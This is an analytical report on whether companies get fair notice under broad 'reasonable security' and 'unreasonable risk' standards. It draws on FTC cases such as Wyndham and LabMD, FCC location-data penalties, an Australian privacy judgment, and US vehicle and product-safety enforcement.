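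In 2007 the FTC issued a guide for businesses with a checklist for a "sound data security plan". It recommended firewalls and strong passwords, warned that hackers try default passwords first, and advised companies to investigate incidents immediately and consider encrypting sensitive data. The guide did not state that section 5 required any of these measures, and the court agreed that the guide alone could not have given Wyndham ascertainable certainty. But the court thought it could have helped Wyndham see that its practices might fail the cost-benefit test.

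Before the first attack on Wyndham, the FTC had also published four or five complaints against other companies over poor cybersecurity. Ambro compared the Wyndham complaint with one from 2006, which accused CardSystems Solutions of storing personal information in a vulnerable format, using weak passwords, failing to limit access between its computers and the internet, and failing to detect intruders. Every allegation against CardSystems had a close counterpart in Wyndham's case.

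Wyndham objected that a complaint is only an accusation, and that the FTC never specified which of the failures it listed had broken the law. The court answered that the commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint, so a company with similar practices learns that they think those practices are unlawful. It also thought the objection was weak for a company that matched every item on an earlier list. A company that matched only two of five items would have a stronger objection.

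The court agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were "of little use" for working out what section 5 required, since the companies that settled admitted no liability and the terms dealt with future conduct. It also acknowledged that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read FTC complaints. When the judges asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult the complaints, the FTC's lawyers could give no example. This did not help Wyndham, because it had not claimed to be unaware of the complaints.

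The decision allowed the FTC's case to continue. The Third Circuit expressly left open whether Wyndham's security had been unreasonable, and how much notice Wyndham would deserve if a court later deferred to the FTC. The court also did not consider whether the statute invited arbitrary enforcement, because Wyndham had raised that point in only a few sentences of a reply brief.

### The file that LabMD exposed

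LabMD, which tested medical samples for cancer, had better security than the FTC alleged at Wyndham, so its case is a harder test of the standard. The company had firewalls, antivirus software, password controls, staff training and a policy against unauthorised programs. In about 2005, someone nevertheless installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The court assumed she had done it herself.

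The billing manager set LimeWire to share her documents folder. Between July 2007 and May 2008, the folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, dates of birth, social security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people. Two to five million people were logged in to the network LimeWire used at any given time.

In February 2008 Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file. It then tried to sell its services to LabMD, claiming that other people were searching for and downloading the file. An administrative law judge later found that this claim was false and part of Tiversa's usual sales pitch. LabMD removed LimeWire and turned down the offer. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

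The FTC brought its case against LabMD in August 2013 through its own internal procedure, in which an administrative law judge hears the evidence and the FTC's commissioners decide any appeal. The commissioners had also voted to bring the case. The FTC alleged seven general failures, including that LabMD had not run penetration tests (simulated attacks to find weak points), had not trained staff adequately, and had used operating systems that their makers no longer supported. As with Wyndham, it alleged that the failures "taken together" amounted to unreasonable security.

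The administrative law judge dismissed the case, ruling that the FTC had not proved that LabMD's security had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. In July 2016 the commissioners reversed his decision. They held that the disclosure of the file itself harmed people's privacy, and that leaving it exposed on LimeWire was likely to cause substantial injury.

This disagreement was about harm, and the judge's ruling on injury was enough to end the case regardless of the quality of LabMD's security. The disagreement still matters for notice, because a company applying section 45(n) in advance has to know what counts as a substantial injury as well as which precautions are worth their cost. The commissioners also rejected LabMD's arguments that the standard was void for vagueness and that it had lacked fair notice.

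### An order to be reasonable

The commissioners then ordered LabMD to establish a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The safeguards had to be "appropriate" to the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The order would last until at least July 2036, although LabMD had already stopped operating and was only storing its old patient data.

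LabMD asked the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, to cancel the order, and the court did so in June 2018. Judge Tjoflat noted that the FTC could have brought a narrower case about LimeWire, which might have led to a clear order telling LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs. The FTC's actual order "contains no prohibitions", he wrote, and required the company to meet a standard of reasonableness that nobody could determine.

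He explained the difficulty by imagining that a court had issued the order and that the FTC asked the court to hold LabMD in contempt, which means punishing it for disobedience. Suppose the FTC says that LabMD's programme is not reasonably designed because it lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The order doesn't mention x, so it gives the judge no basis for choosing between them. The FTC therefore cannot provide the clear and convincing evidence of a violation that contempt requires.

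If the judge instead sided with the FTC and told LabMD to install x, the ruling would add a requirement to the order at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had obeyed it. If the FTC were still dissatisfied, it could come back to ask for y, and then for z. Tjoflat wrote that the FTC would in effect become LabMD's chief executive, and the court its operating officer.

The FTC can also enforce its orders by suing for civil penalties. In 2018 these were up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing violation, so a single violation that lasted a year could have cost LabMD about $15 million. Tjoflat held that such orders must be as specific as those a court enforces through contempt, because the penalties can be just as severe.

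His example is less persuasive than it looks, because courts in negligence cases often choose between experts who disagree about reasonable care without having a list of required precautions. The better reason for treating orders differently is that an order is supposed to tell one company what to do. After a long investigation, the FTC knew LabMD's systems well enough to have named the measures it wanted. But a specific order goes out of date, and a list of security measures written in 2016 would be a poor guide for a company in 2036.

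### Why the two decisions are compatible

A court could follow both *Wyndham* and *LabMD* by holding a company liable for unreasonable security but refusing to enforce an order that merely told it to be reasonable from now on. *Wyndham* concerned whether a company could be liable under a broad statute for its past conduct, while *LabMD* concerned whether a court could enforce an order about future conduct that only repeated the broad standard.

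The Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had negligently failed to maintain a reasonable data security programme, that this had invaded consumers' right of privacy, and that the failure was therefore an unfair practice. It did not find LabMD's security lawful, and it left LabMD's other objections to the order undecided. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, therefore said the court had explicitly sidestepped the question of the FTC's power over data security.

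The opinions differ on one point about liability. Tjoflat wrote that an unfair practice must violate a well-established policy grounded in the Constitution, a statute or the common law, and he identified the common law of negligence as the likely source here. The Third Circuit accepted that section 45(n) might not list every requirement, but none of the additional requirements Wyndham proposed changed its conclusion. The difference may matter little in data security cases, since negligence and section 45(n) both weigh harm against the cost of preventing it.

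Lawyers have also questioned how broadly *LabMD* applies. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* noted that the court did not discuss "fencing-in", a long-standing doctrine that lets the FTC impose terms broader than the violation it found. That doctrine could justify ordering LabMD to do more than remove LimeWire, but it would not obviously cure the order's vagueness, because an order can be broad without being vague.

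Tjoflat's account of how the FTC Act should work suggests another problem with vague findings. He wrote that once the FTC wins a case over a particular practice, that practice in effect becomes an addition to the statute, which other companies can read. A finding that one company's whole security programme was unreasonable adds very little, because it doesn't identify a practice that other companies should avoid.

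### The phone companies' location data

An FCC regulation sets a similar standard for phone carriers, which must take "reasonable measures" to protect certain customer information from unauthorised access. In 2024 the FCC penalised AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and others over customers' location data. The carriers had contracts with companies that collected and resold the data, and outsiders were able to get it from those companies, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) puts the penalties at roughly $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. T-Mobile's was about $80 million.

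The carriers told the FCC that they had no fair notice that its rules covered this kind of location data. That argument concerns the scope of the duty, and a company that lost it could still argue that it had no notice of which measures were reasonable. Because the standard was in the FCC's own regulation, the carriers also had a stronger claim than Wyndham to notice with ascertainable certainty, provided that a court deferred to the agency's reading of the regulation.

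The Supreme Court did not settle either point. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC*, the Court had to decide whether the FCC could, without guaranteeing the carrier a jury trial, order penalties for failing to reasonably safeguard customer data. AT&T and Verizon had paid their penalties and then challenged them in different appeals courts. The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's, and the Second Circuit upheld Verizon's. T-Mobile lost its challenge in the D.C. Circuit in August 2025.

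On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. The orders did not create an obligation to pay, according to ELR's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), and the government still had to prove its case. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* adds that the Constitution does not require a jury at the agency stage because the FCC's factual findings are not conclusive. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) contrasts the ruling with *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Court barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing civil penalties for securities fraud in its internal proceedings.

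A carrier that refuses to pay can therefore make the government prove in court that its measures were unreasonable. This protects the carrier against an agency that is both accuser and judge, but it does little to give carriers notice of what the duty requires. The carrier would find out even later than before. Juries usually give no reasons, so other carriers would learn little from a verdict about which measures would have been enough.

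### Australian Clinical Labs and "reasonable steps"

In October 2025 an Australian court decided that a particular company's security was unreasonable, which neither American appeals court had done. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to take "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances" to protect personal information. In *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)*, Judge Halley (2025) noted that no court had previously interpreted this duty and that the regulator had never sought a civil penalty under the Act.

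Australian Clinical Labs, one of Australia's largest private hospital pathology businesses, bought the assets of a smaller company, Medlab, on 19 December 2021. Medlab's work included fertility assessments and tests for sexually transmitted diseases. About ten weeks after the purchase, a hacking group called Quantum attacked Medlab's computers and demanded a ransom. By June 2022 the group had published 86 gigabytes of data on the dark web, including information about more than 223,000 people.

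Halley started from the words of the Act. The standard was objective, and "circumstances" had a broad meaning that could include the sensitivity of the information, the harm its release could do, the company's size and sophistication, and the cyber threats or earlier attacks it faced.

He then looked at how courts had read similar "reasonable steps" duties in Australian company law. Those courts had considered a company's systems, policies and procedures as a whole. They had not required the best possible steps, or every reasonable step, and there was no "one true path" to compliance. A company could not satisfy the duty just by handing the work to someone else.

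Applying this standard was fairly easy because Australian Clinical Labs had admitted the facts. Medlab's systems had no file encryption and used weak authentication. Its firewalls kept only an hour of activity logs, and Microsoft had stopped supporting its server software in January 2020. The employee who first led the response had no training in handling cyberattacks. Australian Clinical Labs also relied too heavily on an outside security firm, which monitored only 3 of at least 127 affected computers.

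Halley found the company in breach from the day of the purchase, even though it had planned to move Medlab's systems into its own by the end of June 2022. His reasons included its failure to find the weaknesses before buying, so reasonable steps could include checking systems that a company did not yet own.

The agreed penalty was A$5.8 million, of which A$4.2 million was for the security failures and the rest for assessing and reporting the breach too slowly. Because each affected person counted as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum for the security failures was about A$495 billion. The company paid roughly A$19 per person for those failures. Halley thought the total would look too low if judged only by the seriousness of the violations and the company's size. He accepted it because the company had not acted deliberately, had already begun to improve its security, and had cooperated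 with the regulator, the OAIC. Maximum penalties have since risen. The OAIC says they can now reach A$50 million, three times the benefit from the conduct, or 30% of annual turnover for each violation.

The judgment is useful but limited guidance for other companies. It lists circumstances to consider and describes a programme that failed. But companies can't tell from it whether Medlab's systems would have passed with encryption but without longer firewall logs, or which of the failures would have been enough for a breach on its own. Because of the company's admissions, Halley also never had to choose between experts who disagreed about a precaution, the situation in which a duty of reasonable care gives the least warning.

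## Could companies tell in advance what data security was required?

Companies could learn in advance which basic mistakes would break the law, such as storing card numbers in readable text or keeping default passwords. But they had little way of telling whether a fairly careful security programme was careful enough. Regulators have since made some duties clearer, mainly by writing them into rules.

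Companies could learn very little from court decisions about what data security was required. *The Duty of Data Security* (McGeveran, 2019) drew on 163 US decisions in data breach cases from 1993 to 2017. Fewer than two dozen discussed in any depth what the duty required. Eight of those concerned one narrow federal statute, and most of the others considered only whether a duty existed. Customers who sued often lost early because they could not show a harm that the law compensates, and the claims that survived almost always settled. Companies had to learn from regulators instead, above all from the FTC's settlements.

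### Settlements as a kind of case law

Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argued that these settlements worked much like common law, which judges build up case by case. The FTC had few other ways to announce what it wanted. The procedure Congress requires it to use for general consumer protection rules is so slow that, by two lawyers' count in 2010, the agency had not used it for 32 years. When a company settled, the FTC published a complaint describing what the company had done wrong and an order stating what it had to do next.

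Privacy lawyers treated these documents as precedents when they advised clients. Toby Levin, an FTC attorney until 2005, told Solove and Hartzog that the audience for an order was "every similarly situated company", and that the agency sometimes sent warning letters to firms that continued the same practice. Joel Winston, who went into private practice after more than thirty years at the FTC, was surprised by how closely other lawyers read each settlement. The settlements also hardly ever contradicted each other, and past cases only help a company predict the next one if the agency is consistent.

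This evidence comes mainly from privacy specialists and former officials, so it shows what a well-advised company could know. A medical laboratory without a privacy lawyer may never have seen an FTC complaint. The article also covers privacy in general, where many companies faced complaints for breaking their own published promises. A company can check whether it is following its own privacy policy more easily than it can judge whether its network is secure enough.

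Solove and Hartzog conceded that settlements differ from judgments. A settlement with one company doesn't bind the FTC in its dealings with others. No court decides the case, and a company may settle to avoid publicity even if it could have won. Terms that suit one company may not suit firms of a different size.

### What settlements leave out

Critics had made these points more harshly for years. Scott (2008), in *The FTC, The Unfairness Doctrine and Data Security Breach Litigation*, wrote that the FTC had given "no meaningful guidance" on which security failures it considered unfair. In an article's subtitle, Stegmaier and Bartnick (2013) called the FTC's data security requirements "hidden." Stegmaier (2014), a lawyer who regularly appeared before the FTC, testified to a House committee about the agency's data security cases.

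One objection is that a settlement is a bargain, so nobody tests the FTC's evidence or its view of the law. A more serious objection, at least for a company seeking guidance, is that settlements never show a defendant winning. A barge owner who read the old barge cases could compare his conduct with that of owners the courts had excused and owners they had found at fault. But the FTC usually doesn't explain why it closes an investigation, so a company could read fifty complaints and never see a security programme that the agency thought good enough.

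*FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"* adds that the FTC's process differs greatly from ordinary litigation, so its settlements probably contain different requirements from those that courts would have developed. Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and Jan Rybnicek made a related complaint about competition law, where the FTC also relies on a few broad words. According to the summary reproduced in PogoWasRight's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, their 2014 article called for formal guidelines in place of case-by-case settlements.

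Both sides found support in *Wyndham*. Solove (2015) thought the Third Circuit had reached a conclusion similar to his own, because it compared Wyndham's failures with those in earlier FTC cases. *FTC's UnCommon Law* (2015), a set of critical slides, quotes the passages in which the court played down the FTC's guide and consent orders. Both readings are accurate but incomplete, because the court gave more weight to the FTC's complaints than to its consent orders.

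### What the complaints had in common

Researchers have tried to work out the FTC's standard by coding its cases. Breaux and Baumer (2011) examined 19 enforcement actions over a ten-year period and derived 39 security requirements from them. For the Atlantic Council's *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*, researchers started with 306 consumer protection cases that the FTC had tagged "privacy and security" and kept 47 from 2002 to 2024. All 47 rested only on section 5 and involved a weakness in an information system or a break-in by outsiders. The researchers set aside three complaints about specific false claims, such as a promise of end-to-end encryption, and sorted the security failures in the other 44 by hand.

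Twenty of those 44 complaints, dated from 2005 to 2024, listed storing consumer information without encryption as an unreasonable practice. A company that read even a handful of the complaints would almost certainly have learned this. Notice alone was apparently not enough to stop the practice, since companies were still doing it nearly twenty years later.

The cases give little guidance on less basic questions. They average about two a year, over a period in which companies moved much of their data to the cloud, and they include only companies that the FTC chose to charge. Coding the cases can show which failures recur, but not how many other firms had the same weakness and faced no FTC action, or how much security would have satisfied the agency.

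### Fourteen frameworks and the same programme

McGeveran looked beyond the FTC and compared fourteen "frameworks" that tell companies to protect personal data. Seven came from the law, including federal rules for health care and finance, consumer protection cases and state regulations. The other seven, which he classed as private, included the payment card industry's standard, a professional certification and the questions insurers ask before they sell cyber insurance. (He put the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, in this group, although NIST is a federal agency.)

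All fourteen frameworks called for a company to assess its risks and respond reasonably. Most also set out the same routine, in which the company assesses its risks, writes a policy, puts someone in charge, trains its staff, audits the results and starts again. They were less detailed about technology, but many included access controls and encryption of sensitive data. Some also identified what McGeveran calls "worst practices". His leading example is Equifax, the credit reporting agency, which reported a breach affecting 143 million people after it failed to install a software fix that had been available for two months. He calls it "balderdash" to claim that companies could not know their duty.

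Several of the fourteen sources borrowed from each other, which makes their agreement less impressive. For example, California's attorney general pointed companies to a private list of controls, and Ohio wrote private frameworks into a statute. But the borrowing hardly matters for notice, because a company needs to find the same advice wherever it looks, and it could do so on these points.

A bigger problem is that the frameworks' shared routine closely resembles the programme in the FTC's order against LabMD, which the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce because it set no definite standard. The order, quoted in Boshell's *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, required LabMD to put an employee in charge, assess its risks, adopt "reasonable safeguards", choose its suppliers carefully and adjust the programme over time. McGeveran thought the court was mistaken,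 and he was right that such programmes were normal. But fourteen documents that tell a company to choose reasonable safeguards don't help it decide whether it needs a particular one.

Hurwitz (2019), in *Response to McGeveran's The Duty of Data Security*, went further and argued that the duty McGeveran had found was really one of subjective reasonableness, which "offers no clarity at all". The argument has some merit, because companies largely measure themselves against their own risk assessments and, under the NIST framework, also decide how much risk to accept. Still, "no clarity at all" seems too strong. An outsider could have told Equifax before the breach that it needed to install the fix, whatever its own assessment had concluded.

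McGeveran also argued that precise rules would be a "straitjacket" because threats and defences change too quickly. But a Massachusetts regulation already required companies to encrypt personal information on laptops where technically feasible, and not to rely on passwords set by the supplier. Neither requirement seems too rigid, and the FTC later moved towards precise rules too.

### The FTC's orders after *LabMD*

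For most of two decades, the FTC used almost the same wording in its orders whatever the company had done, according to the Atlantic Council. After the Eleventh Circuit's decision in 2018, the agency began tailoring its orders to the failures in each case. Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote in January 2020 that the new orders required specific safeguards such as yearly staff training, patch management and encryption. The orders also kept some general terms so that they could last the usual twenty years.

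A company under one of these orders knows much better what it has to do, but other companies learn less from the order. The FTC can demand more in a settlement than the law requires of everyone, so a retailer that reads that another firm must train its staff yearly can't tell whether training its own staff every two years would break the law. *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* notes that the word "reasonableness" nearly disappeared from the orders but stayed in the complaints. The test for liability was therefore no more specific than before. Truth on the Market's *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020) judged the changes insufficient because settlements still lacked the accumulated precedent that makes common law informative.

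The change in wording is well documented, but there is little evidence on whether it made the companies more secure.

### The Safeguards Rule

The Safeguards Rule goes further than the new orders because it applies to a whole class of firms at once. The FTC's version covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and car dealers that arrange loans. The original rule required a security programme "appropriate" to the firm, with dedicated staff, a risk assessment, controls, supervision of suppliers and regular review. The FTC amended it in 2021, and the main additions took effect in June 2023. A covered firm must now:

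- encrypt customer information, both in storage and when sending it over outside networks;
- use multifactor authentication, which combines a password with something else such as a code sent to a phone, for anyone who logs in to its information systems;
- dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless it has a legitimate need to keep it;
- monitor its systems continuously, or else run a simulated attack every year and scan for weaknesses every six months.

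A lender can check whether it meets most items on this list without estimating any probabilities. Some judgement is still needed, because the person in charge of security may approve a "reasonably equivalent" access control in writing, or another safeguard where encryption is infeasible. Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from parts of the rule, including the testing schedule. The rule also still requires an appropriate programme overall, so a firm could satisfy every item and still not comply.

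Two commissioners dissented from the amendments, in part because they preferred the flexibility of the old rule. The evidence so far doesn't show whether they were right. Since May 2024, covered firms have had to tell the FTC when someone obtains unencrypted information about 500 or more consumers without authorisation. These reports should eventually show how often covered firms suffer serious breaches, but there are no equivalent reports from before the amendments for comparison.

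### Ohio's safe harbour

In 2018 Ohio gave companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches, without requiring them to do anything new. A company can use the defence if it had a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework listed in the statute. The list includes NIST's cybersecurity framework and the CIS Controls, a privately developed set of security measures. A company that handles payment cards can rely on the card industry's standard only if it also follows another listed framework. When a publisher revises its framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

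A company in Ohio therefore knows which documents to read, which it couldn't learn from section 5. How much else it learns depends on the framework. The CIS Controls list particular measures, while NIST's framework mostly leaves the company to work out its own priorities. Because of the word "reasonably", a court also has to decide how closely the programme must match the framework, and the company has to prove that it did. The statute states that it sets no minimum standard, so ignoring it doesn't by itself make a company careless.

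The protection applies only to tort claims such as negligence, and doesn't stop the FTC from bringing a case or a business partner from suing over a broken contract. Since so few data breach suits get as far as a ruling on the company's security, courts will have few chances to explain what "reasonably conforms" means. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, but there is little evidence on whether companies in Ohio became more secure.

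### The Sedona Conference's test

Lists of measures still leave the question of whether a company should have added one more control. Tschider, in *Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty*, observes that organisations regularly analyse their cybersecurity risks but may not understand which practices a court would call reasonable. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, offered a way to connect the two in its 2021 *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test*. A company's security is unreasonable if

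B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is the burden of the controls, P is the probability of harm, and H is the size of the harm. Subscript 1 refers to the controls the company had, and subscript 2 to the controls it would have had with the extra measure. This is Hand's test from the barge case, comparing the extra burden with the reduction in expected harm.

Suppose a retailer has a 4% chance each year of a breach that would cause $10 million in harm. It is considering multifactor authentication, which makes a break-in less likely, and splitting its network into separate parts, which limits how much an intruder can reach.

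| Controls | Added cost per year | Chance of a breach | Harm from a breach | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present controls | none | 4% | $10 million | $400,000 |
| With multifactor authentication | $120,000 | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| With a split network | $90,000 | 4% | $6 million | $240,000 |
| With both | $210,000 | 1% | $6 million | $60,000 |

Multifactor authentication costs $120,000 and prevents $300,000 of expected harm, so it is unreasonable for the retailer to do without it. Once it is in place, the retailer may leave out splitting the network, which would cost $90,000 and prevent only $40,000 more harm, cutting the expected total from $100,000 to $60,000. Without multifactor authentication, splitting the network would look necessary, because it would prevent $160,000 of harm for the same $90,000.

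Whether the retailer needs a split network therefore depends on what other controls it has. The FTC thus has good reason to judge a company's failures "taken together", as it did with Wyndham and LabMD. But those complaints are hard for other companies to use, because a company with a different mix of controls can't tell which of the listed failures would matter in its own case.

As with Hand's test, the result is only as good as the estimates. McGeveran points out that data security lacks the impartial measurements that regulators use to set pollution limits, and that insurers have had trouble pricing the risk for the same reason. The test is also a private proposal that no court has to adopt. It is still useful in practice because a company can do the calculation before a breach and record its reasons, which should look better to a judge than a calculation done afterwards.

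### Basic failures and close choices

By about 2015, a company with ordinary legal advice could have known that it needed to change default passwords, use firewalls and encrypt sensitive data. It could also have known to check its systems for well-known weaknesses, because the FTC had taken action against more than a dozen companies that had not. Agencies tend to pursue serious failures, so companies mainly learn from these cases what to avoid, which Boshell describes as a list of "do-nots". Companies could also have predicted that they had a duty to have some kind of security programme, but it was harder to predict what the programme had to include.

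Multifactor authentication was recommended for years before it was clearly required. The FTC's 2015 guide only suggested that companies consider it. California's attorney general wrote that companies "should" use it for critical systems and sensitive data. New York's financial regulator then required it for people logging in from outside a company's network, unless the head of security approved an equivalent. Most firms under the Safeguards Rule had no clear requirement until June 2023. A retailer outside those rules that relied on strong passwords in 2018 would have found respectable advice to do more, but no clear statement that passwords alone were unlawful.

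LabMD had its own policy against file-sharing programs, so it plainly knew that LimeWire was a risk. But it could not look up how often it had to check its computers for programs that employees had installed anyway. A yearly check might have been enough, or the law might have required software that blocked such programs automatically. The FTC and LabMD litigated for five years, and no court decided which the law required.

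## How do product and workplace safety laws handle the same problem?

Laws on vehicles, consumer products and workplaces also require firms to address an "unreasonable risk" or a "recognized hazard", often without listing which precautions are sufficient. Legislators passed most of these laws in the 1960s and 1970s, so courts have had longer than in data security to work out how much notice a firm should get. American courts have mostly required regulators to state their case in detail. Britain puts more of the burden on employers, but also publishes codes describing in advance what will usually be enough to comply.

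### Truck wheels that broke

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires carmakers to warn owners about any safety-related defect. Since 1974 carmakers have also had to repair these defects at their own expense. The Act aims to protect the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents", a phrase Congress left open on purpose. Senator Magnuson, who chaired the committee, said nobody could spell out in legislation what was reasonable, and he hoped people would apply common sense.

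The first appeal about these provisions, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), concerned a three-piece wheel that General Motors (GM) had fitted to about 200,000 pickup trucks. In 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote to the federal road safety agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about an accident in which one of the wheels had failed. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with large campers. The agency disagreed and in 1970 directed GM to notify owners of a defect.

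GM challenged the directive, and the government sued to enforce it. The government produced sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner known to have reported one.

The D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if it suffers a "significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, but the test excludes failures from ordinary age and wear. The court rejected the trial judge's view that a large number of failures was a defect whatever had caused them. It also rejected GM's argument that only failures on trucks loaded within its stated limits should count.

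The judges relied partly on the word "unreasonable", which they read as a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost. Carmakers have to allow for owners who somewhat overload their vehicles, but they don't have to build brakes that never wear out or a wheel that survives four times its specified load. GM could not plausibly claim that overloading was unexpected, since its own lawyer had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion".

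A significant number of failures need not be a large percentage. Whether a number is significant depends on how often similar parts fail and how much the part matters to safety. Even 1,503 failures would have been less than 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels that GM had fitted, and GM did not deny that the number was significant.

For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, the government has to prove a significant number of failures and an unreasonable risk, but it doesn't have to explain why the part failed. The maker can avoid liability by proving that gross and unforeseeable abuse was the cause. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back for a trial on that question because some owners had plainly far exceeded the weight limit. One loaded truck weighed 9,700 pounds, while GM's ratings for trucks with these wheels ran from 5,500 to 6,700 pounds. GM's position was still weak, because a plate on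 every truck listed the maximum as 7,500 pounds.

Under this test, a carmaker gets notice from the complaints and warranty claims it receives, usually before the regulator sees a pattern. It can't look up how many failures will count as significant, and NHTSA expressly declined to define a safety-related defect by rule. That uncertainty is easier to accept than it was for LabMD, because the carmaker's main duty is to warn owners and fix the part.

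But a record of failures doesn't help an engineer who is choosing a wheel for a truck that nobody has driven. It also helps less when people disagree about the danger, whereas nobody in the wheels case doubted that a broken wheel was dangerous. Early signs of trouble may not be enough for the regulator to win, either. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a later D.C. Circuit case about GM's X-car, the government lost because it had not proved a defect across the whole class of cars, even though GM's own test drivers had complained in 1978 that the rear wheels locked too early.

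### A seat belt test with a missing instruction

NHTSA can also write exact safety standards, which ought to give carmakers better notice. But in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency because its standard left out one instruction.

Standard 210 covers the anchorages that hold seat belts to a car. They have to withstand a pull that rises to 3,000 pounds over thirty seconds and then hold for another ten. The tester applies the force to an L-shaped metal block that stands in for a person's pelvis, but the standard didn't specify where on the seat to put the block.

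Chrysler tested its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus designs with the block against the seat back, and certified the cars. A laboratory working for NHTSA then put the block further forward to keep the belt's buckles and webbing from breaking, and one rear anchorage gave way after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds. NHTSA demanded a recall of roughly 91,000 cars.

NHTSA argued that Chrysler should have known what the test required, because a 1991 notice had told manufacturers to presume that a car must pass under every test condition a standard left unspecified. It also argued that Chrysler could have found the right range of positions, between 2 and 6.5 inches from the seat back, in a different standard.

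The trial judge found that a careful manufacturer could not have worked this out, but he ordered Chrysler to recall the cars anyway because he thought a recall required no notice. The D.C. Circuit reversed his order. It reasoned that an expensive recall takes a company's property just as a fine does, so the company must first be able to identify the requirement with "ascertainable certainty". NHTSA's own diagram of the test showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had itself tested cars that way. Its laboratory's test also used a height and angle outside the range in the other standard.

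A number in a rule gives notice only if firms also know how the regulator will measure it. A law that set a maximum score for AI models on a test of dangerous capabilities could fail in the same way, because a model's score may depend on the tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. Regulators can easily fix the omission once someone notices it. The D.C. Circuit noted that NHTSA could have written the range into Standard 210 or included a reference to the other standard.

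The decision gives firms only limited protection, because the court confined its ruling to cases without a safety defect. NHTSA never claimed that the cars were unsafe. If the anchorages had been coming loose on the road, the agency could have tried to order a recall on that ground, no matter how unclear the standard was.

Ringgenberg (1999) also pointed out that the D.C. Circuit was following two conflicting lines of cases. In the older line, an agency could apply a new reading of its regulation to past conduct if the public interest was important enough. *Chrysler* belongs to the newer line, so the company's victory was probably less certain in advance than the opinion's tone suggests.

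### Reporting a danger before anyone is sure

Consumer product law deals with uncertainty by making companies share what they know. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report potentially dangerous products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). They must report "immediately" when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that "could create a substantial product hazard", or that the product creates "an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death".

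The CPSC reads "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025). A company that isn't sure may investigate first, and the CPSC presumes that ten working days are enough.

The CPSC's regulations list factors for deciding whether a product has a defect:

- how useful and necessary the product is;
- what kind of injury it could cause, and to whom;
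- how obvious the danger is, and whether warnings and instructions reduce it;
- whether the company could foresee that people would misuse it.

Under the regulations, for example, a sharp knife isn't defective, because it has to be sharp to work. A kite made of electrically conductive material is defective if it is long enough to catch on a power line while someone on the ground can still reach it, even though the material makes it more attractive.

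If a product has a defect, the company has to consider whether the hazard could be substantial. That depends on the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold, and the severity and likelihood of injury. Even one defective product can be a substantial hazard if the injury would be serious.

None of these factors has a fixed weight, so a company may find it hard to predict what the CPSC will decide. But to comply, it only has to recognise that its information points to a possible hazard, which is easier than judging whether the design is safe enough. Reporting usually costs much less than a recall, and the regulations let a company report without admitting that the product is defective.

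The best-known prosecution under section 15(b) involved dehumidifiers that caught fire. Simon Chu and Charley Loh were executives and part-owners of Gree USA, which imported the dehumidifiers. According to the indictment, both men received reports of the danger as early as September 2012 and knew they had to tell the CPSC. Prosecutors alleged that they kept quiet for at least six months and kept selling the product because they did not want to pay for a recall. In its recall announcement, the CPSC reported more than 450 fires and $19 million in property losses.

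The Gree companies agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016 and to $91 million in criminal penalties and forfeitures in 2021. In November 2023 a jury convicted Chu and Loh of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the CPSC, but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Their case was the first criminal case against executives for failing to report under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers*.

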